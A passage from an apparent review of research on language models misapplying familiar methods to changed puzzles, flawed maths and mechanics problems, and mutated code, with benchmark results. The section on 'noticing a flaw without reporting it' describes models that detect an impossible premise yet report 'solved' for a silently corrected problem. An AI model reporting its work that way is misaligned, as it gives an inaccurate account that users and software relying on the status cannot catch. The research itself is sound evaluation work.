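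Chen and colleagues also argue that stronger models can be more susceptible because they have learned the common patterns too well. They base this on a plot of each model's accuracy on the first versions against its trap rate. Among the ten general-purpose models, the two rise together, with a correlation of about 0.76. However, ten models is a small sample, and the two measures are not independent, because a model that leans towards the first diagnosis regardless of the changed detail will score well on the first version and badly on the second. An independent test of medical ability would be a better measure of strength. Model size does not support the claim either, since the trap rate fell from 54.2% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 43.3% for the largest.

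### Rules and exceptions in invented words

What a model remembers about medicine or famous riddles can interfere with a test. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) avoids this by using invented words. The model might be told that Kitylus normally glow and that Bim is a Kitylu, which makes it likely that Bim glows. It might then be told that Bim is an exception. After each new fact, the model must say whether the conclusion still holds, and a program works out the correct answer from the rules.

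Most models accepted supporting facts more readily than exceptions. In conversations about default rules like this one, when GPT-5.1 had answered "yes" and a new fact should have changed the answer to "no", it was right only 3.5% of the time, compared with about 97% when the new fact supported its "yes". When a new fact weakened the conclusion, GPT-5-mini correctly said so 95.4% of the time but changed its answer only 20.3% of the time. Other models did much better. For Gemma-4-31B, the gap between supporting facts and exceptions was only 9 points. The study did not test people, so it can't show whether they would revise their answers more reliably.

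Turning on reasoning mode reduced Qwen3-32B's gap from 67 points to about 1 point. The model could evidently apply a stated exception, at least in simple rules about unfamiliar things. Yet it did much worse on the changed puzzles when reasoning was on. A likely explanation is that extended reasoning about a famous puzzle gave the model more opportunity to return to the familiar solution, whereas the rules with invented words had no familiar solution.

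## Engineering and mathematics problems made impossible by a false premise

A changed condition can also make a problem unanswerable, because a necessary fact is missing or the stated facts contradict each other. A familiar method may still produce a number, but the right response is to point out the flaw. A model that doesn't may have missed the flaw, or may have noticed it and answered anyway.

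### Problems with a missing number

One school problem asks how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The answer is 540 metres, but the problem can't be solved without the length of a sprint. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed one number from each of 582 such problems and had people check that they could no longer be solved. They counted a model as abstaining if it pointed out the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing fact. GPT-4o abstained on 46.9% of the problems and o1 on 55.7%, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 abstained on only 16.5%.

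A judge model found at least one doubt about whether the problem was solvable in 95.5% of R1's responses to these problems. These responses were also more than twice as long as R1's responses to the complete versions. The 95.5% figure probably overstates how often R1 recognised the gap, because a passing doubt was enough to count. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted only explicit recognition that information was missing or ambiguous. By that standard, a Qwen3 reasoning model with 30 billion parameters recognised the gap in 52.9% of flawed problems but abstained on only 21.1%.

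Contradictory facts can lead to the same behaviour. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) gave R1 a problem in which Mariah uses a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which is 91 yards. The problem also states that she used 182 yards. In its reasoning, R1 identified the conflict and suggested it might be a misprint. It then calculated with 182 yards and didn't mention the conflict in its final answer.

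### A beam that lifts off the ground

Those models are now old, and a careful reader can find such flaws without much calculation. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, tested 14 models, many of them released in 2026, on mechanics problems whose flaws are harder to find. They wrote 30 twin pairs, six for each of five kinds of flaw:

- a load greater than a beam can carry
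- a gauge reading that contradicts the way a beam moves
- a curved strip, described as a switch, that is too shallow to snap from one position to another
- a turbine disk that spins faster than the speed at which it would burst
- a disk that is supposedly still tight on its shaft after a test has loosened it

Two programs using different numerical methods solved every problem, and their results had to agree to one part in a million on every graded number. For three of the five kinds, OpenSees, an independent engineering program, also confirmed every planted flaw. Yang and Wang discarded problems for which another reading of the text would noticeably change the answer. The two programs used the same physical assumptions, so their agreement rules out most calculation errors but not errors in those assumptions.

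One pair concerns a steel beam, 7.8 metres long, that rests on ground which can push up on it but can't pull it down. A load of 130 kilonewtons presses on it 3.7 metres from the left end, and one of 510 kilonewtons presses 6.2 metres from that end. Their combined force acts at

(130 × 3.7 + 510 × 6.2) / (130 + 510) = 5.69 metres.

A perfectly rigid beam on such ground stays in contact along its whole length only if the combined force acts within its middle third, here between 2.6 and 5.2 metres. The force acts to the right of that range, so the left end rises. When the full calculation includes the steel beam's bending, its first 2.15 metres lift off and its left end rises by 3.49 mm.

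The problem also gives a gauge reading at the left end, which is 3.49 mm upward in the valid version and 2.84 mm downward in the flawed one. The downward reading is impossible under the stated loads. Both versions ask the same five questions, such as how much of the beam touches the ground. The valid version is somewhat easier than an ordinary problem because the reading supplies one of the five answers.

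Four models responded to the flawed version in different ways:

- GPT-6-Astra calculated that the end should rise by about 3.49 mm, explained that this contradicted the gauge, and reported "cannot solve".
- Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed out the contradiction, but it ignored the gauge, gave the correct solution for a beam that lifts off, and reported "solved".
- Claude Sonnet 5 considered whether the end had lifted and concluded that the gauge proved it had not. It then solved the problem as if the whole beam touched the ground.
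- Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the reading without checking it and used it in its calculation.

Sonnet 5 misapplied a pattern by using a method for beams in full contact on a beam that is not in full contact. Fable 5.1 used the right method for the loads and the ground, but wrongly claimed to have solved a problem that, as stated, has no solution.

### Solving and rejecting scored apart

Every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not mention that a problem might be flawed. A program graded the numbers, usually allowing an error of 1%, and counted a reply as a rejection if the status was "cannot solve" or a required answer was missing. Rejecting the flawed twin is correct, while rejecting the valid one is a false alarm. The models also solved 25 ordinary problems of the same five kinds. The table shows ten of the 14 models. Fable, Opus and Sonnet are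 Claude models.

| Model | Ordinary problems solved (of 25) | Valid twins solved (of 30) | Flawed twins rejected (of 30) | False alarms (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Opus 5.5 | 23 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 22 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| Fable 5.1 | 23 | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 25 | 29 | 23 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 18 | 28 | 1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 19 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
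| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 | 10 | 14 |

Three models rejected every flawed problem and accepted every valid one. Across all 14 models, those that solved more problems also tended to reject more flawed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.70. But Opus 4.8 solved 25 of the valid versions and rejected only five of the 25 matching flawed ones, so inability to do the mechanics can't explain most of its failures. GPT-5.5 solved fewer valid versions, 18, but rejected 16 of the matching flawed ones.

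The valid twins are necessary to distinguish finding a flaw from refusing to calculate. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected ten flawed problems, but it also rejected 14 valid ones, each time giving only the reason that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. The other 13 models rejected flawed problems 279 times and named the planted flaw in 275 of those cases.

Some wrong answers to the ordinary problems matched textbook shortcuts. One shortcut for the curved strip assumes that it bends in a single simple shape. In a sample problem, the force needed to snap the strip, calculated this way, is within 0.3% of the correct value, but the bending moment at the clamps is off by 68%. Four of Sonnet 5's wrong answers matched this shortcut, and three matched shortcuts for the disks.

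Yang and Wang say that the wrong answers of mid-ranking models are mostly shortcuts, but they list only 11 wrong answers that match a shortcut, while the 12 models that solved at least one ordinary problem failed 55 times in total. Seven of the 11 matches came from Sonnet 5, which was at a disadvantage because Yang and Wang chose the kinds of problem partly by checking what it got wrong.

### Noticing a flaw without reporting it

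Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of their 90 flawed problems, although all 12 replies stated the flaw. In 11 of them, the model then solved a corrected problem and still reported "solved". In the other, Opus 5 gave a number that matched no possible state of the beam in the problem.

A score based only on the status would treat these 12 replies like Haiku 4.5's, although Haiku 4.5 never checked the gauge. A model that doesn't notice a failed condition needs to check more, while one that notices it needs a better way to report it. An engineer who reads the whole reply can see that the model changed the problem, but software that reads only the status can't. In five of the 11 corrected answers, the model explained the change only in its prose, not in the structured answer that software would read.

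Correcting the problem can be reasonable. Eight of the 12 replies concerned the gauge, and because real gauges fail, an engineer might also ignore a reading that contradicts the mechanics. Other replies are harder to defend. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in eight of its 23 failures, but in five of those eight it still gave numbers for a state that can't exist, such as the stresses left in a beam after a load that would have made it collapse.

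Two AI models classified the failures by type, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but no human expert checked the labels. The claim about corrected answers has further support because Yang and Wang also compared the returned numbers with the solutions of the corrected problems.

In a follow-up, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested whether the models had simply miscalculated the limits. They gave the models problems about beams with loads set a known amount above or below the collapse load, and separately asked them to calculate that load. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected at most two of 20 impossible beams and accepted some loads 10% to 30% beyond collapse. Their typical error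 in calculating the collapse load was at most 0.014%, far too small to explain those failures.

The researchers then wrote new problems and used two prompts for each. In one, they requested all the numbers and told the model to decline if any of them had no valid value. In the other, they asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed. Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 impossible designs when asked for all the numbers, but rejected all 40 when asked only whether the design was possible. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted six of 20 impossible beams with the first prompt and rejected all 20 with the second. Neither model rejected a valid design with either prompt. Because the two prompts were sent in separate calls, the results show that the models could recognise the flaw, but not that they had recognised it while writing the full answer.

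Opus 5 rejected 14 of 20 impossible beams when the question asked only for the impossible quantity, and 18 of 20 when it also asked for three valid ones. The number of rejections should have fallen if the model accepts impossible beams because rejecting one also discards the valid answers, since a single status covers the whole reply.

Ambiguous wording in the problems explains some failures but not most. Each beam has two sections of different strength that meet at the middle support, and the original text did not state that the weaker section sets the limit there. Using the stronger section's limit would make 14 of the 20 impossible problems solvable. When the researchers stated the rule and declared the data exact, Opus 5 rejected only five of the 20 problems, up from none. In 13 of the other 15 replies, it stated that the load was impossible but still reported "solved".

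The strongest models had largely overcome the problem. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible beams and disks in the main tests, and GPT-6-Astra rejected 69. Some of the impossible designs were only 0.01% beyond the limit. None of the three rejected any of the 70 valid designs.

### Warnings and a "flawed" status

A better way to report flaws may help a model that notices a flaw but reports "solved". In their first study, Yang and Wang retested four models and offered the status "flawed" in place of "cannot solve". They also asked the model to choose a type of defect and give a reason, but did not tell it to check for flaws. In the table, the first number in each cell is for "cannot solve" and the second is for "flawed". A model got a pair right if it solved the valid problem and rejected its flawed twin. Sonnet 5 completed only 16 comparable pairs because the researchers reached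 a usage limit.

| Model | Pairs | Flawed twins rejected | Valid twins solved | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 30 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

Rejection rose sharply in three of the four models, and the fourth, Sonnet 5.5, had little room to improve. Three models solved fewer problems, but only four or five fewer each, so chance may account for part of the decline. The new status probably helped Opus 5 mainly with reporting, because that model had stated the flaw in all its earlier failures. Opus 4.8 had not stated the flaw in most of its failures, so the mention of defects may also have prompted it to check.

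With the old status, Opus 5 rejected only 12 of the 30 problems, although it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in three earlier runs with the same prompt. Either the model behind the service had changed within about a day, or its behaviour varies more than three runs could show. A gap of ten problems between two models tested once each is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

A warning to check for flaws had a similar effect on nine of the pairs. Five Claude models together rejected 18 of 45 flawed problems with neither the warning nor the new status, 43 with the warning alone, 43 with the new status alone, and 44 with both. The researchers ran these tests at different times, so the similar totals don't prove that the two changes work equally well. In the wider group of 14 models, the warning and new status together increased false alarms for five of them. GPT-5.5 already rejected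 all nine flawed problems, and with the warning the number of pairs it got right fell from seven to four.

Warnings also helped with flawed mathematics. Li and colleagues tested 15 models on a set of 1,200 problems, including the yarn problem, with and without an instruction to check the premises. All 15 reported more flaws when told to check, and o4-mini's rate rose the most, from 4.0% to 74.2%. The researchers gave this instruction only with flawed problems, so they could not measure how often it would make a model reject a sound one.

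Gu and colleagues tested sound problems as well as flawed ones. They instructed two reasoning models to check that all the necessary information was present before solving. The Qwen3 model then detected 72.8% of the gaps, up from 52.9%, and abstained on 65.8% of the flawed problems, up from 21.1%, so the instruction improved both checking and reporting. Its accuracy on sound problems fell slightly, from 97.5% to 94.0%. The other model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, abstained on 52.7% of the flawed problems, up from 18.6%, and its accuracy on sound problems fell from 91.8% to 89.1%.

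The same researchers also trained the models to write a verdict, "answerable" or "unanswerable", before starting on a solution. The training rewarded a model for stopping as soon as it wrote "unanswerable". Abstention rose to 72.4% for Qwen3 and 88.5% for the DeepSeek model. After noticing a gap, both models abstained more than 99% of the time, which is close to what the reward required. They also refused 5.3% and 7.6% of sound problems, respectively, up from none before training. For Qwen3, the instruction alone could produce most of the improvement.

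In their follow-up, Yang and Wang tried a different kind of warning. They told models that a wrong answer would lose nine points, the kind of penalty Kalai and colleagues had proposed. Opus 4.8 then rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from five, with no false alarms. But Haiku 5.5, the successor to Haiku 4.5, rejected 16 of 20 valid beams under the same rule. Giving Opus 5 a Python tool made no detectable difference. Its code often printed a limit below the stated load or speed, but the model still reported "solved".

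A model can sometimes give a more useful response than a refusal. *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, a 2026 paper on missing premises, recommends that a model ask for the missing fact or give an answer that depends on it. For the problem about James, a model could reply that he runs nine times the length of one sprint each week. Fable 5.1 could not report a solution that holds only if the gauge is wrong, because the format allowed only "solved" or "cannot solve".

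## Programming tasks and programs with one rule changed

Running a changed program shows exactly what it returns, whereas people can disagree about the right answer to a changed riddle. Experimenters use this to check models that either write code for a task whose logic has changed in one place or predict the output of a program with one small change. Two studies, one of each kind, have results that seem to conflict about how well models handle such changes.

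### Changing a task through its solution

In *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to rewrite two public collections of Python tasks. MBPP+ has 378 short, introductory problems, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 harder ones. For each task, GPT-5 changed one piece of logic in the reference solution and kept the function's inputs the same. It then edited the task description to match the new code, changing as little of the wording as possible.

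One BigCodeBench task asks for a function that makes a random list and returns it together with its k largest numbers. The changed task asks for the k smallest. The two reference solutions differ in one line:

```python
largest_numbers = heapq.nlargest(k, numbers)    # original task
largest_numbers = heapq.nsmallest(k, numbers)   # changed task
```

If the list is 4, 9, 2, 7 and k is 2, the right answer changes from the two largest numbers, 9 and 7, to the two smallest, 2 and 4. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from 2024, solved the original task and failed the changed one. Zhang and colleagues print both reference solutions but not the model's wrong answer, so readers can't tell whether the model returned the largest numbers again.

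The researchers used GPT-5 to check whether each new task's description matched its solution and whether the difficulty had stayed the same. They also ran each new solution on its new tests. Four experienced programmers reviewed every pair and rated 91% of the changed MBPP+ tasks and 79% of the changed BigCodeBench tasks about as hard as the originals. The rest were split almost evenly between easier and harder.

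GPT-5's wording could have made the tasks harder to follow, so the researchers also had GPT-5 reword the originals without changing their meaning. On average, general-purpose Qwen2.5 models lost none of their accuracy on the reworded MBPP+ tasks and 5% of it on the reworded BigCodeBench tasks. When the logic changed, they lost 12% of their accuracy on MBPP+ and 46% on BigCodeBench.

Models that reuse a method without checking its conditions would produce this result, but so would faulty tests. For MBPP+, the researchers kept the official test inputs and used the new solution to calculate the expected outputs. For BigCodeBench, they had to construct new tests. Even if the reference solution passes these tests, a different correct program might fail them. The rewording check kept the original tests, so it could not reveal such faults in the new ones. These faults may explain part of the larger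 loss on BigCodeBench.

### An index of harmful memorisation

The right answer to the k-smallest task is almost a copy of the old solution, so similar code is not a fault in itself. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), models had to build software projects that already existed in public, and a large overlap with the public code was far from a guarantee that a model had solved the task. Claude Fable 5's code overlapped with the public code by more than 50% on 30 tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol's overlap never exceeded 15%.

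Zhang and colleagues therefore count similarity against a model only when its accuracy also falls. By *harmful memorisation* they mean that a model solves the original task but fails the changed one with code that still closely resembles the old solution. The term describes behaviour and does not imply that the task was in the training data. Their index is

mean similarity to the old solution × relative loss of accuracy.

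The relative loss is the drop in accuracy from original to changed tasks, as a fraction of the original accuracy, or zero if accuracy rises. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and averages two measures. One compares the structure of the two programs, and the other counts the token edits needed to turn one into the other.

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, and its answers to the changed tasks have an average similarity of 0.7 to the old solutions. The relative loss is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25, so the index is 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175. If accuracy had stayed at 80%, the index would be zero no matter how similar the answers were to the old solutions.

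Averaging can hide which answers were similar. Imagine two models that each solve four original tasks and then three of the four changed ones. The first model's wrong answer has a similarity of 0.9, and its right answers each have 0.5. The second model's wrong answer has 0.3, and its right answers each have 0.7. Both models average 0.6 and get an index of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, although only the first seems to have reused the old solution. Zhang and colleagues also report a version that averages over the tasks the model originally solved, counting similarity only where it fails the changed task. The first model then gets 0.9/4 = 0.225 and the second 0.3/4 = 0.075.

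Neither version tests whether the wrong program still solves the original task. Running it on the original task's tests would show this, because a program that passes them has reverted to the original behavior. The measured similarities were also low. On BigCodeBench they averaged 0.27 for the general Qwen2.5 models and 0.32 for the Qwen2.5 models trained further on code, so the typical answer was not close to a copy of the original.

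### Model size, difficulty and type of edit

The table shows accuracy on the original and changed tasks for four general Qwen2.5 models, with the index for each collection.

| Parameters | MBPP+ accuracy | MBPP+ index | BigCodeBench accuracy | BigCodeBench index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 58% → 46% | 0.060 | 23% → 10% | 0.144 |
| 7 billion | 69% → 63% | 0.024 | 38% → 20% | 0.130 |
| 14 billion | 70% → 67% | 0.011 | 39% → 25% | 0.084 |
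| 32 billion | 75% → 77% | 0.000 | 44% → 27% | 0.114 |

The loss shrank steadily with model size on the easy tasks and disappeared in the largest model, but on the hard tasks even the largest model lost 39% of its accuracy. Its index was higher than the 14-billion-parameter model's, mainly because its code resembled the old solutions more. Llama 4 Maverick, released in 2025, showed the same contrast, losing 3% of its accuracy on MBPP+ and 40% on BigCodeBench. All the models in the study are now old, and none is a reasoning model.

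The effect varied with the type of edit. On MBPP+, the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 64% to 49% when the edit changed a constraint, such as the step size of a loop or the limit in an inequality. Its accuracy rose from 72% to 81% when the edit reversed the logic, for example from the maximum to the minimum. This is probably because training data contain plenty of code for both the maximum and the minimum, but fewer examples of unusual step sizes. However, these groups have only 86 and 68 tasks.

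On BigCodeBench, accuracy losses varied less between kinds of edit. The same model's largest loss was 45% of its accuracy, when the edit transformed the data before the main calculation, for instance by taking logarithms. Such an edit can add a step to the task, so some of the loss may be due to extra difficulty.

### Training on solutions or on results

Zhang and colleagues also trained some models further on BigCodeBench and tested them on 228 tasks they had held back. They used either *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce the reference solutions, or reinforcement learning with PPO. In reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

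| Training | Original tasks solved | Similarity | Relative loss | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 0.19 | 37% | 0.072 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 27.6% | 0.41 | 44% | 0.182 |
| Reinforcement learning | 26.8% | 0.22 | 36% | 0.080 |

Supervised fine-tuning multiplied the index by 2.5, while reinforcement learning barely changed it. Two Qwen2.5 models followed the same pattern. Longer training also raised the index. Between an early and a late stage of supervised fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's index rose from 0.154 to 0.222, and its accuracy on original tasks rose from 36.0% to 42.5%.

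Most of the increase for Llama came from similarity, which more than doubled. A model trained to reproduce reference solutions will tend to write in their style, even when its answer is right. The percentages imply that the model solved about 37 changed tasks before the extra training, 35 after supervised fine-tuning and 39 after reinforcement learning. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The experiment clearly shows that supervised fine-tuning made the models' code more like the reference solutions, but it is weak evidence that the models became worse at following a changed rule.

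### Predicting the output of a changed program

Software engineers have long used *mutation* to check whether a set of tests is thorough. They make a small change to a correct program, such as replacing + with −, and see whether any test fails. Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues used the same technique to test models in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025). They gave a model a program and an input and asked for the output, without letting it run the program.

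Their mutations changed one of five things: an arithmetic operator, a comparison such as < or <=, a logical operator (`and` or `or`), a keyword such as `continue` or `break`, or a number. One of the programs copies part of a list:

```python
def slice(lst, start, end):
    result = []
    for i in range(len(lst)):
        if i >= start and i < end:
            result.append(lst[i])
    return result
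```

With the list [10, 20, 30, 40, 50], a start of 2 and an end of 5, the function returns [30, 40, 50]. The mutation replaces >= with >, which excludes the item at position 2, so the function returns [40, 50]. A model that still answers [30, 40, 50] has reverted to the original program's behavior. Treating the change as a typo doesn't justify that answer, because the instructions were to follow the program exactly as written, even if it was incorrect. The symbol > also keeps its normal meaning, unlike in tests that redefine operators.

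For each program, the researchers tried every possible mutation and kept the mutants that ran without error and changed the output. They then chose the mutant whose executed lines were most similar to the original's, so that the change would not make the program much easier or harder to follow.

They applied this procedure to three sets of programs:

- 112 common list functions written by GPT-4o, including sorting and binary search, which the models had probably seen in many forms
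- 100 programs assembled at random from basic list operations, which were unlikely to resemble anything in the training data
- 374 problems built from people's solutions to LeetCode programming contests, about half of them from before the models' training data ended and half from afterwards

The table gives the accuracy of six of the ten models on the first two sets. The reversion column shows how often a model gave the original function's output for a mutated common function. It excludes functions that return only true or false.

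| Model and release date | Common functions, original | Common functions, mutated | Reversion | Random programs, original | Random programs, mutated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B, Nov 2023 | 91.7% | 37.3% | 54.0% | 45.8% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 100.0% | 80.1% | 16.0% | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Nov 2024 | 99.6% | 73.4% | 26.1% | 85.7% | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Jan 2025 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 0.6% | 97.7% | 98.9% |
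| o3-mini, Jan 2025 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| QwQ-32B, Mar 2025 | 100.0% | 95.7% | 3.0% | 98.1% | 97.9% |

DeepSeek-Coder-33B reverted on more than half of the mutated common functions, and 77% of the time on programs of around 15 lines. The last three models, all reasoning models, almost never reverted, so a failure that had affected most answers nearly disappeared from this test within about 16 months.

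The random programs serve as a control. Mutating them hardly changed any model's accuracy, so mutated programs are not harder to trace in general. The older models' drop in accuracy on mutated common functions must therefore have come largely from familiarity with the originals. This is much clearer evidence of misapplied patterns than a drop in accuracy alone, which could simply mean that the changed problems were harder.

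The contest solutions gave intermediate results. On problems from before its training data ended, GPT-4o scored 91.2% on the original programs and 77.9% on the mutated ones. On later problems, which it could not have seen, its score still dropped from 89.4% to 79.6%. Using new problems therefore doesn't fully prevent reversion, probably because people solve them with familiar code. o3-mini scored at least 99.8% on every version.

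In a second experiment, the researchers showed a model both versions of a program, without mentioning mutation, and let it choose the one it was more confident about. o3-mini chose the original 97.4% of the time for the common functions and 50.8% of the time for the random programs. It apparently recognised the usual form of a function, but it still got the right answer when it had to trace the unusual form.

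A third way to test how well a model reads code is to ask it to describe a program. *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-4 summarised a method that returns the smallest element of a heap, a structure that keeps items partly ordered. After a mutation made the method return the last element instead, GPT-4 gave the same summary, so a programmer relying on it would miss the fault.

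### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Zhang and colleagues found large losses on hard tasks, while Yang and colleagues found almost none in the best models. Much of the contrast comes from the choice of models, because Zhang and colleagues tested no reasoning models, the kind that did so well at tracing. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had trouble in both studies. It reverted on 26.1% of the mutated common functions, and its index on BigCodeBench was 0.118.

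When a model traces a program, the program and its input completely determine the output, so writing out each step correctly will lead to the right answer even if the program looks familiar. To write a program, though, a model has to choose the steps itself, and its habits can influence that choice. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models followed coding instructions more than 99% of the time when these matched their default way of writing code. The rate was about 9 percentage points lower for instructions that went against those defaults.

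Difficulty also matters. The largest Qwen2.5 model lost nothing on the easy MBPP+ tasks but solved only 44% of the original BigCodeBench tasks. Yang and colleagues used short programs, and *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) reports that models that do well on such programs struggle with code from real projects. Testing reasoning models on changed BigCodeBench tasks would help separate these explanations.

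### A hundred versions of one question

Testing a model on only two versions of a problem can mislead if it happens to do unusually well or badly on one of them. *Turbulence* (2023) introduces a test with 60 question templates and 100 versions of each, for a total of 6,000 questions. In one template, the task is to write a function that adds up the even integers in a list between two positions, including both ends. Only the positions change between versions, such as 1 and 8 in one and 100 and 200 in another.

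In *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson asked 22 models each question five times at each of two randomness settings. They calculated three scores for each template. Suppose a template had only four versions, and a model solved them in 5, 5, 3 and 0 of its five attempts. Its *accuracy* is 0.65 (13 of 20 attempts). Its *correctness potential*, the share of versions it solved at least once, is 0.75. Its *consistent correctness*, the share it solved every time, is 0.5.

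The best models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a median accuracy above 0.95 across the 60 templates, but each did unusually badly on 9 to 14 of them. Repeated attempts did not remove the problem. Correctness potential was also unusually low on 8 to 13 templates, and the models failed some versions of those questions all five times.

Changing the list positions in a task does not normally invalidate the method, so these failures differ from misapplied patterns. They are closer to failures on the simple edits in MATH-Perturb, which tested whether a model could carry out a known method with new details. Some versions look strange. In one, the task is to return all the elements between positions 0 and 1, excluding both ends, so the correct result is always an empty list. A model might misinterpret the question, but ordinary code for the general case would return the right answer.

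Writing fair questions was also difficult. Two experienced programmers tried one version of every template before the main experiment. As a result, the researchers reworded 10 templates and corrected the answer-checking code in 10 cases. The study included no reasoning models, partly because of the cost, so it provides little evidence about current systems.

### Results for models from 2026

Newer tests of tracing use longer runs. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, took 400 cases from 371 programs and gave each program a shorter and a longer input. In one case, a loop repeats 5 times on the shorter input and 1,002 times on the longer one. With high reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted 93.0% of the final outputs for the shorter inputs and 77.0% for the longer ones. Asked for the values of several variables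 partway through the longer run, it was right 65.5% of the time. With minimal reasoning, it scored only 46.2% on the shorter inputs, which shows how much tracing depends on working through the steps.

None of these programs contained a misleading change, so the errors are not reversions. But they limit what we can conclude from the near-perfect scores of early 2025. A model can handle a familiar-looking mutation correctly in a 15-line function and still make mistakes tracing a loop that runs a thousand times. In a longer program, a researcher would have to compare each wrong answer with the original program's output to distinguish the two kinds of error.

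*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) pairs coding problems that have a known fast method with similar problems that don't. One pair concerns colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. The two-colour version can be solved by colouring one point red, its neighbours blue, their neighbours red, and so on until every point has a colour or two linked points clash. This works because each choice forces the next. With three colours, a red point's neighbour could be blue or green, so the choice is no longer forced and the method doesn't settle the question.

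GPT-5.6 Sol solved every two-colour problem and 52.4% of the three-colour ones. Across 12 such pairs of problem types, it solved 94.4% of the easier kind and 68.4% of the harder kind. The harder problems are *NP-complete*, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, so they would be more difficult even for a model that always chose the right method. Across all 12 models, the largest group of failures on the harder problems (44.1%) was programs that crashed, often because the code was malformed or cut off. The gap is therefore poor evidence of how often the models used the two-colour method, or its equivalent, where it doesn't apply.

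In *AlgoBench*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) changed programming contest problems so that the original algorithm would give wrong answers or run too slowly, then checked directly whether models still used it. One change turns a fixed list into one that is updated while the program runs. For a fixed list, a program can store running totals and find the sum of any stretch with one subtraction. The list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 has the running totals 3, 4, 8, 9, 14, so the second to fourth values add up to 9 − 3 = 6. If the third value then changes from 4 to 10, the correct sum is 12, but the stored totals still give 6.

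Recalculating the totals after every update would give the right answer, but 200,000 updates to a list of 200,000 values could take 40 billion steps. The intended solution stores the sums of blocks of different sizes, so each update changes only a few sums. The old method therefore works only if the list stays fixed or is short enough to recalculate the totals in time.

When asked to write code straight away, GPT-5.4 solved 92.3% of the original problems and 55.8% of the changed ones. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 86.5% and 56.5%. An automatic check of the code's structure found the old algorithm in 19.2% of GPT-5.4's failures and 12.8% of Opus 4.5's, so most of their failures had other causes. The failures with the old algorithm made up about 8% of GPT-5.4's answers to changed problems and 6% of Opus 4.5's.

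The drop is hard to interpret for several reasons. The changed problems often need more advanced algorithms than the originals. Contamination may also have inflated the scores on the originals. GPT-4o solved 82.4% of the originals from 2020 but only 63.8% of those from 2024, while its scores on their changed versions stayed around 40% to 44%. The two newest models were tested on only 52 problems each, and the paper's tables list GPT-4o's score on changed problems as both 50.0% and 72.7%.

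Asking the models to reason before writing code raised GPT-5.4's score on the changed problems to 69.9% and Opus 4.5's to 74.1%. Showing them the original problem helped about as much, but the old algorithm then made up a larger share of their failures, 27.5% for GPT-5.4 and 17.7% for Opus 4.5. Huang and colleagues similarly found that showing models the original solution to a changed mathematics problem both helped and harmed their performance.

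One AlgoBench problem shows that ordinary tests can miss a misapplied pattern. The task is to choose whole items with the greatest total value within a weight limit. Taking the items with the most value per kilogram first is correct only if items can be divided. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms, one item weighs 6 kilograms and is worth 9, and two others weigh 5 kilograms and are worth 7 each. Under this rule, the 6-kilogram item is chosen first and leaves no room for another, so the total is 9, although the other two together are worth 14. The models' programs used this rule and passed every functional test. The researchers found the mistake only because they also checked which algorithm each program used.

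## Redefined operators and unfamiliar programming languages

In Python, a programmer can make two built-in functions trade names with a single line:

```python
len, print = print, len
```

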